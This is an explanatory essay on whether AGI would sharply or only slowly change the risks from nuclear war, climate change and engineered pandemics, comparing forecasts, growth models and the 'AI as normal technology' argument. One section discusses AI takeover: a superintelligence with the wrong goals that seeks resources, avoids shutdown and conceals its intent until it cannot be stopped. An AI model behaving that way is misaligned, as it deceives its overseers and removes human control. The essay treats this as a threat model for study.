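# AGI, superintelligence and the risks from nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology

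## The threats as they stand, and what AGI would add

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of that work. People who study worldwide disasters ask how either would affect the dangers humanity already faces, chiefly nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They grade those dangers by how bad the worst outcome could be. A global catastrophe is harm on a world scale, such as the death of a large share of humanity. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A war that killed half the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if civilisation never recovered.

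At the end of 2026 no AI system meets the definition of AGI, though the gap has narrowed quickly. AI agents working on their own often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for years a central open problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 choose the experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task, from a pool of 24 experts. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do the rest of cognitive work range from next year to several decades away.

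### What "discontinuity" can mean

A discontinuity is a change so fast or so large that past trends are no longer a guide to a risk. People who apply the word to AGI may mean that it would arrive within months, before governments or armies could adjust. They may mean that it would make possible something no state could do before, however much it spent, such as tracking every missile submarine at sea. Or they may mean that it would change the order in which risks rank as threats to humanity.

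One of these claims can be true while another is false. AGI could arrive within a single year but provide only cheap, plentiful expert labour, doing what a large enough human staff could already do. Submarine tracking could improve gradually over thirty years and still eventually undermine deterrence. AI could also change the ranking of dangers by adding a larger one, even if the older dangers stay the same.

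The atomic bomb is a useful precedent for AGI. It was an abrupt new power in 1945, but the United States had only a handful of bombs. Nuclear war could plausibly have ended civilisation only later, once the superpowers had built thousands of weapons and the missiles to carry them. Evidence that AI is improving quickly therefore bears on how fast change might come, but hardly at all on whether anyone will be able to find nuclear-armed submarines.

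### Nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, publishes the standard public count of warheads. Its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the world total at 12,187 in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles and available for use, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia and the United States own about 83% of the usable warheads. China has around 620 and is expanding its arsenal fastest. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the usable stockpile grew by about 130 warheads in a year.

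Nuclear-armed states are usually thought to be restrained by the threat of a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already absorbed a nuclear attack. An attacker gains little by going first unless it can destroy nearly all of its opponent's warheads. If a surprise attack destroyed 98% of a state's 1,500 deployed warheads, the remaining 30 would be enough to wreck 30 cities. States therefore hide warheads in submarines, move them on trucks, or keep them ready to launch on warning of an attack. China used to store almost all its warheads apart from their missiles. Kristensen and Korda think it may now deploy up to 34, apparently to strengthen its second strike. One of the main disputes about AGI's effects is whether it could find and destroy the warheads that would otherwise survive a first strike.

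New START, signed in 2010, capped the United States and Russia, which have the two largest nuclear arsenals, at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired in February 2026, leaving them without a bilateral limit for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, wrote in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the central limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen, repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue, but no negotiations are under way.

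With the treaty's end, outsiders such as Kristensen and Korda also lost its declarations, which were a source of official data on deployed forces. SIPRI expects both countries to increase their deployments, Russia mainly by putting more warheads on each missile.

How many people a nuclear war would kill depends heavily on nuclear winter, which scientists disagree about. In the proposed mechanism, heat from burning cities lifts soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and the soot blocks sunlight for years. Temperatures drop and harvests fail, including in countries that took no part in the war. Modellers commonly compare 5 million tonnes of soot, from a war between India and Pakistan, with 150 million tonnes from one between the United States and Russia. For the larger case, Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that famine would kill more than five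 billion people. Other effects look small by comparison. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that ozone loss after the smaller war would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths over the following century.

Researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot at high altitude would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether soot from a nuclear war would get there. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress, found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the war to its effects, and declined to give an outcome for any war scenario. It judged the uncertainty to be greatest about the fires and their smoke, and about how societies would respond. It also noted that many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than now exist, and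 that some assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. Its own large scenario uses 2,000 warheads, roughly the number on high alert today.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university and civilian government scientists mostly expect severe cooling, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross thinks institutional interest explains much of the doubt. That may be right, but it doesn't settle how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

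Even the severe estimates leave billions alive. The philosopher Toby Ord said in *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk updating his 2020 book *The Precipice*, that no known scientific pathway leads from a war with current arsenals to human extinction. He added that the arsenals were likely to grow.

### Climate change

Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to UN Environment Programme (UNEP) figures reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP could not tell whether emissions were rising or falling. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuels will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, down 0.4%, partly because the conflict in Iran has cut oil use. Adding deforestation and other land-use changes brings the projected total to 43.3 billion tonnes, slightly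 more than in 2025. The world can emit about 150 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide before warming reaches 1.5°C, which will take three and a half years at the present rate.

UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under present policies, or 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected 2.8°C under present policies, down from 3.1°C the year before.

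Warming of that size would do enormous harm, but few specialists expect it to cause extinction. Ord argues that the existential risk comes from more extreme warming, and that this has become less likely. Emissions have stayed well below the worst of the standard scenarios. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, with a 95% chance that the true value is below 5°C.

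Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming. The concentration is now 427.7 parts per million, 54% above its pre-industrial level, or about six tenths of a doubling. If each doubling adds 4°C, the top of the likely range, 6°C of warming would take one and a half doublings, or roughly 785 parts per million. At today's pace, the concentration would take more than a century to reach that level. This estimate leaves out other greenhouse gases and any large release of carbon from thawing ground, so warming could exceed it. The latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also puts several kinds of severe harm at lower temperatures than the previous one did. Still, nobody has convincingly described how such harm would lead to the death of everyone.

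### Natural and engineered pandemics

A natural pandemic starts with a pathogen that evolved without human design and usually reached people from animals. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 300,000 years, which puts a rough upper limit on the chance that such a disease will end the species. If all natural causes together had carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction each year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 5%. The total natural risk is therefore probably below 1 in 1,000 per century, and disease is only part of it. The past is an imperfect guide, because air travel and crowded cities raise the risk while modern medicine lowers it.

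An engineered pandemic starts with a pathogen that people have altered or built, whether it escapes by accident or someone releases it on purpose. Humanity's long survival doesn't show that this risk is low, because nobody had the means to engineer a pathogen until recently. A designer could also aim for a combination of traits that natural selection does not tend to favour. Ord worries about attackers, but also about well-meaning scientists who make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, since laboratories have a poor record of containing them. He says credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. One very encouraging result of the pandemic was that several vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years.

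### Published estimates

Ord's book gives his own probabilities for each cause over the next hundred years. The main alternative is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023). The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of short-range forecasts about world events, and 80 specialists, many of them in the risks concerned.

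| Cause | *The Precipice*: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Ord's revision, 2024 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Specialists: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | up | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | down | no question | no question |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | mixed (all pandemics) | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI | 10% | mixed | 0.38% | 3% |
| All causes | about 17% | none given | 1% | 6% |

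Ord's revisions say only whether a risk has gone up or down, because he had rounded his original figures so heavily that nothing since had changed them. His estimate for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters', but their estimates for engineered pandemics differ by a factor of more than 300.

Ord's estimates and the tournament's differ partly because Ord included permanent collapse, while the tournament asked only about extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Most of the difference comes from method. Ord weighed the evidence for each cause and chose a round number for its risk, warning that any of these numbers could easily be three times too high or too low. The tournament's participants forecast alone, then argued in teams for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, and the organisers took medians. The superforecasters and specialists hardly converged. Superforecasters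 tend to start from how rarely such disasters have happened, and specialists from how one could happen. Specialists are also self-selected, since people who think a danger is serious are more likely to spend a career on it.

Estimates of very small probabilities are also fragile because they can depend almost entirely on a theory the forecaster thinks is unlikely. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that the chance of extinction from some cause is one in a billion, and gives the remaining 1% to a theory that puts it at one in a hundred. The overall estimate is about one in ten thousand, nearly all of it from the second theory. Another forecaster who agreed on all the facts but gave that theory a hundredth of the weight would report a risk about a hundred times smaller.

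The order of the risks can reverse depending on the outcome being forecast. The tournament also asked about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing one by 2100 and AI about 2%, while specialists gave nuclear war 8% and AI 12%. The superforecasters therefore ranked nuclear war above AI as a cause of mass death but well below it as a cause of extinction.

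All these forecasts predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 review of the early results found that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

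## The view that AGI would change every other risk

Separate estimates of the risks from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are much less useful if one invention could change all three risks. The idea that AI could do so goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good called this rapid, self-reinforcing progress an intelligence explosion, and concluded that people would not need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine.

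Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which quotations often leave out. He also thought someone would probably build it before 2000. That forecast was wrong, but the error barely weakens his argument, which didn't depend on a date. A bigger problem is his inference that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion", because each improvement could be smaller than the last, or harder to find.

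### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether anyone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. That depends partly on the length of takeoff, the period between AGI and superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would have rivals close behind it throughout a ten-year takeoff, but in a one-month takeoff it could reach superintelligence before anyone else had AGI. The project, or the AI itself, could then stop others from catching up. Either could also change the older risks by abolishing every nuclear arsenal or dictating the world's energy policy.

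The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to take over the world. In *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on Bostrom's book, Walker attributes this to human considerations that might not restrain a dominant AI. That is probably only part of the explanation, since it's far from clear that a few atomic bombs could have subdued the Soviet Union.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the common objection that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, and that rivals would trade, steal technology and form coalitions. A toy calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also suggests that a leader could pull further ahead. The ratio between two economies stays the same if both grow at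 the same constant rate, but a fixed head start becomes a widening gap if growth accelerates. In the paper's example, the leader's economy is 20 times the size of its rival's at one point and about 150 times at the next.

Even a gap that large might not be decisive against a nuclear-armed state. The American economy is already about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet North Korea's few dozen warheads still deter an attack. Bostrom's argument therefore depends heavily on whether AGI could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, or shoot down whatever survived.

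### The argument step by step

MacAskill, a philosopher, and Moorhouse, a researcher on long-term risks, don't need a single winner for their version. It runs roughly as follows:

1. New technology comes from intelligence, so more research effort produces more technology.
2. Once AI can do research, its owners can copy it and run it faster than a human brain.
3. Total research effort then grows at the pace of AI, which is far faster than the number of human researchers grows.
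4. Decades' worth of invention therefore arrive within a few years.
5. Governments, laws and treaties don't speed up to match, so people face more dangerous decisions with less time for each.

Intelligence may matter less to technology than this view assumes. Bostrom attributed human dominance over other animals to a slight cognitive edge. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to his book, cites the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection that much larger increases in brain size, long before humans, had brought no comparable power. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but no more technology. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, an essay from a careers charity that holds a version of this view, concedes that institutions and culture may also be essential to progress, and that AI might not supply them.

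AGI's effect on research would depend heavily on how many copies could run. 80,000 Hours says that the first AI able to replace a human engineer might run as anything from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies. The world has roughly ten million researchers, so a few thousand more would hardly be noticeable, while a hundred million would transform research. The number of copies will depend largely on how soon AGI comes and how much hardware exists by then.

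### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. Together these gains come to more than tenfold a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about as fast. The computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold a year. If AI companies used both the lower running costs and the added computing power to run more copies, the AI workforce would grow about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so AI's growth rate would be about 600 times higher.

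They then work out how much research effort a century of progress in ten years would take, using a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so doubling effort raises the pace of progress by only 68%. Dividing by A^2.4 reflects new ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. When research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by a steady 1.25% a year.

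To make technology advance ten times as fast for a decade, research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold. It then has to grow by 40% a year, or 29-fold over the decade, to keep up the pace as ideas become harder to find. The total increase is about 620-fold. Without the initial jump, effort has to roughly double every year.

Their conservative scenario begins when AI already matches all human research effort and power shortages have stopped training runs from growing. AI research effort still rises fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade, which their model converts into more than 300 years of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the increase in effort needed for a century of progress in a decade to 10,000-fold. The increase in the conservative scenario is a thousand times larger than that. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more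 likely than not, provided that countries don't agree to slow AI down.

That huge margin depends on the formula. In the original model, enough extra thinking can make up for almost any shortage of laboratories. A footnote crediting the economist Phil Trammell tries a different assumption, in which AI researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel and progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase then gives technological growth of 19.6% a year, not far above 15%, which is ten times the normal rate in that version. The paper acknowledges that its case is no longer clear on this assumption, especially since the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

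It may be weaker than they suggest, because 19.6% is the rate at the end of the decade. If effort rises fivefold a year from the start, progress averages about seven times its normal pace, so the decade brings about 70 years of progress, which would still be extraordinary. But much depends on whether laboratories, factories and trials hold research back, which is also the main dispute with people who expect AGI to change the world slowly.

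The century of progress is also an average across all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and other work that needs few physical experiments. They say the average could reach a century even if medicine made no progress. Vaccines and clean energy both need a lot of physical testing, so the fields that matter most for the older dangers could be among the slower ones.

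### Institutions that do not speed up

To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

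But slow institutions delay technology as well as oversight. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it had to give 15 days' public notice. If every invention had to wait for procedures like these, a century's worth of inventions could not come into use in ten years. The argument depends on institutions being both too slow to govern new technology and too weak to delay it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that any country that waived its permit requirements would soon have most of the world's industry.

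That reply is stronger for factories and weapons than for medicine. A new vaccine needs trials and approval, but someone planning to release a pathogen needs neither. Unless governments speed up approval in advance, harmful inventions could often arrive before the protections against them.

The authors use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling could change the value of the future by at least a thousandth. Their list includes:

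- AI takeover
- highly destructive technologies
- new ways to concentrate power or lock in one group's values
- the legal and moral status of AI agents and digital minds
- the ownership of resources in space
- competitive pressure to act recklessly
- damage to public reasoning
- the capture and sharing of new wealth
- unknown unknowns

Nuclear war and pandemics come up mainly under destructive technologies, and climate change hardly comes up at all.

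### How AGI could remove the older dangers

Baum (2014) argues in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* that if AGI works as intended, threats such as nuclear weapons and global warming could go away. Cheap clean energy would cut emissions. Faster vaccine design, better detection of new pathogens and indoor ultraviolet lights that kill germs would make pandemics easier to stop.

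MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could also help with arms control, though it is less obviously a research problem. They say nearly every major country would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but compliance is very hard to verify. AI delegates could examine both sides' secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. AI could also monitor compliance without exposing unrelated military information.

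Invention alone would not achieve all of this. Good verification would let nuclear states disarm safely, but it would not make them want to, and some value their weapons for reasons that have little to do with the fear that others would cheat. Clean energy technology also has to be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for new power plants and advanced factories at one to three years, not counting delays for permits. How much AGI would reduce the climate risk therefore depends on how fast countries build and adopt what it invents.

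### How AGI could make them worse

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots. In one of their illustrations, automated industry doubles about every two and a half years, so it would grow a thousandfold in about 25 years. They think doubling times of months are possible. An economy a thousand times larger could build a thousand times as many warheads. They think today's arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but that arsenals orders of magnitude larger would be much more likely to cause one.

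Deterrence could fail much sooner. A state with an effective missile defence could launch a first strike without fearing retaliation, and a rival might attack before the defence was ready. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe similar fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis. AGI could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war even if it never provided these capabilities.

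The worry about pandemics is that cheaper gene synthesis and expert help would let more people engineer a pathogen. The worry about climate is more remote. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth, their waste heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees. That much power is about 5,000 times what humanity produces now, so the worry is more about runaway industrial growth than this century's emissions.

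### Loss of control as a rival risk

The older dangers could also stay the same size but become minor compared with the danger from superintelligence itself. AI companies train their systems by rewarding good behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Whatever a system's goals are, it can usually pursue them better if it has more resources and isn't shut down. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to take control from people, and to hide that intention until nobody could stop it. It would not have to hate anyone to do this. The Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, noted that human survival requires scarce resources, and that AIs might have other uses for them.

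The size of the existential risk from AI is very uncertain. 80,000 Hours reports that in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that this risk is large or that there is none.

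If the chance of an AI takeover is anywhere near 5%, that risk matters more than the risk of extinction from nuclear war, going by published estimates. Survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild, but after an AI takeover people would no longer decide what happened to nuclear arsenals or the climate.

Building AGI to remove other dangers is therefore risky. Baum imagines an AGI with a 50% chance of killing everyone, in a world where humanity otherwise has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. Launching it raises the chance of survival from 40% to 50%, but only if a successful AGI removes every other threat. If it left more than a 20% risk from those threats, humanity would be safer without it. Ord's estimates for the next century make building AGI for this purpose look worse, because he puts the risk from AI at 10% and his figures imply only about 8% for everything else. Over many centuries,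 building it could look better, because the danger of nuclear war recurs every year while humanity might go through the arrival of AGI only once.

Some people conclude that the only problem that matters is AI alignment, or making AI pursue the goals people intend. They argue that if alignment fails, the other problems no longer matter, and if it succeeds, superintelligence can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this because a war or an engineered pandemic could come before superintelligence exists to help. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to build superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share.

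## The view that even very capable AI would change these risks slowly

If laboratories, factories and governments set the pace of change, even extremely capable AI might need decades to make much difference to the risks from nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but they think this will take decades and that people and organisations will mostly stay in control of AI. They call this their median forecast and say they don't know what would come afterwards.

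### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish stages of AI progress that people often conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. In a slide presentation with the same title as the essay, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, when organisations and laws may have to change.

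The main historical comparison for this view is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power made little visible difference to productivity. The large gains came only when factory owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Change is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, an American medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had spotted the sepsis first. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old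 statistical methods.

Delays in licensing and construction could limit how much time AI saves. Suppose a new kind of power plant takes five years to invent and 15 years to license and build in large numbers. An AI that invented it overnight would cut the total from 20 years to 15, and a far more capable AI would save almost no more time.

Unlike electricity, AGI could redesign a factory itself, and it might also write the licence application, plan the construction and direct the robots. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design cannot remove them. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. An AI could write an excellent modernisation plan, but airlines, unions and legislators would still have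 to accept it. Because of such limits, Narayanan and Kapoor pay little attention to an intelligence explosion, which the philosopher David Thorstad doubts would happen at all.

The argument for slow change is convincing for air traffic control, but less so for something a government badly wants. The United States built its first atomic bombs in about three years, largely because it feared that Germany would get them first.

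### How fast people have taken up AI

Researchers disagree even about how quickly AI is spreading now. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40% of American employees used AI at work, twice the share two years earlier, and that the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

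Each of those gains is a quarter of the matching share of hours, so the study in effect assumed that AI makes an hour of work 25% more productive. Even using AI for every working hour would then raise productivity by only 25%. That assumption would not hold for an AGI that could do the whole job, so the figures are better evidence of how slowly habits change than of how large the eventual effect will be.

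A forecast from 2021 supports the distinction between technical progress and its consequences. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, described what he expected AI to be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, and Kokotajlo has conceded the latter point.

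### Attackers do not have to wait

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of this in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), since American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But he thought AI's risks were abnormal, because AI can gain dangerous abilities that its developers didn't expect. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their argument about slow diffusion concerned jobs, and that they had a different one about misuse. An attacker does not have to reorganise a company or wait for a regulator. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand an attack.

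They present this as a recap of the original essay, but it greatly narrows what we can infer from slow diffusion about the older dangers. The essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs deeper analysis. The diffusion argument therefore works well for clean energy and fairly well for vaccines, but it hardly applies to someone using a freely available model to help design a pathogen, or to a secret military programme for finding submarines. Other obstacles could still slow such efforts. A bioweapon maker, for example, needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill.

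Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. That requires competent government, which they think the United States has too little of. In May 2026 they could not point to any concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both they and people who expect superintelligence soon support. Slow institutions are therefore a problem for their approach too, especially as the best freely available models are only months behind the leading ones.

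### Limits on any intelligence

The political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, tries to set limits on what even a superintelligence could do. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. He begins with the laws of physics, which mean, for instance, that AGI will not invent faster-than-light travel. This rules out very little of military interest, since even the atomic bomb was possible within those laws.

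Acting at random gives a weaker side more protection against a cleverer enemy, but it helps little against one with far more resources. If a general privately picks one of ten attack routes at random, even a far more intelligent enemy can't predict the choice before the order goes out. A defender who can guard only one route will miss the attack nine times out of ten. A defender with enough forces to guard all ten doesn't need to predict the choice.

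Some events also depend on countless details that nobody can observe. Fearon thinks that a superintelligence in 2025 could not have said whether it would rain in Beijing on 5 May 2026, or whether the United States and China will go to war in 2028. It could offer odds, but great-power wars are so rare and so different from one another that it would be hard to tell whether the odds were accurate. The same problem affects any complicated military plan that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. Better sensors would help with missing information, but they would not test the forecasts or the plans.

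Fearon cites *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 RAND paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, which discusses how physics and computational complexity limit what computers can do. Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, and for some problems the work grows extremely fast. A plan with 300 yes-or-no decisions has about 2 × 10^90 possible versions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could try them all.

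Clever methods can often avoid trying every version, and an approximate answer is usually good enough. But the Unique Games Conjecture, which an AI-generated proof from OpenAI settled in October, implies that approximation has limits too. For many problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving problems that most computer scientists think have no fast solution. This limit applies to AI too, but only in the hardest cases, and many practical problems are much easier.

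Fearon's remaining limit, the difficulty of getting many people to act together, is the most important one for the gradual view. An AI might design a superb drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small decisions and retrain the armed forces, while wanting different things and keeping information to themselves. Fearon cites Arrow's theorem, a result in economics. Under the theorem, no method can always combine individuals' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few mild conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result, so an AI could not find such a method either.

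The theorem rules out perfect collective choice, but a state with AGI would only need to organise itself better than its rivals. The difficulty also shrinks if machines replace many of the people who have to agree, as they would for a dictator with automated factories and a robot army. This limit is therefore strong while AI depends on human workers, but much weaker in the automated economy that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

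### Threats that nobody can describe

Fearon proposed these limits because he thinks arguments about superintelligence often resemble Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If people can credit AGI with any power that physics allows, they can imagine a way around any defence. For example, if a country disconnects its nuclear command systems from outside networks, someone can suppose that AGI brainwashes the operators.

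No government can prepare for an unlimited list of threats. If governments faced such a list, Fearon says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build AGI first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They add that when the possible loss is human extinction, it would be foolish to ignore the danger even if it probably isn't real.

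They are right about the probability, and the history of disease also shows that people can take useful precautions against something they don't understand. Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began isolating travellers from plague areas in 1377, more than five centuries before anyone identified the plague bacterium. Slowing AI development could similarly reduce a danger that nobody can describe in detail. But Fearon's complaint still applies to more specific decisions, because a navy can't use a vague fear of superintelligence to decide whether to buy quieter submarines or more missile launchers.

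The two sides also partly discuss different dangers. Fearon mainly addresses whether AGI would let one state dominate another, and says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people on their own initiative.

### Proofs, programs and power plants

The AI results of 2026 count against parts of the gradual view. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, but AI agents can now often do a day's programming unaided. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought there were relatively few real-world mental tasks in which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. After the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, research mathematics looks like a good candidate for one of those tasks.

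Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues have partly acknowledged the change in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. In May 2026 they examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google released neither the code nor the logs, and did not report checking whether the agents had copied existing systems. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues still accepted that evidence was mounting that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

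AI has improved quickly at mathematics and software partly because answers in these fields are quick to check. A computer can check a formal proof or run many of a program's tests in seconds, and developers can train AI on the results. At one check a second, a single machine can do about 31 million a year, while a six-month medical trial allows two rounds a year. Running more trials at once would test more ideas, but each would still take six months.

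Self-driving cars show the same contrast. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Car companies also improved their systems through repeated practice, but they took more than two decades because they could not let cars learn by crashing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks attended a talk in 1987 about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich. It took another 20 years and a competition run by the American military research agency DARPA before the public began to think such cars might be practical.

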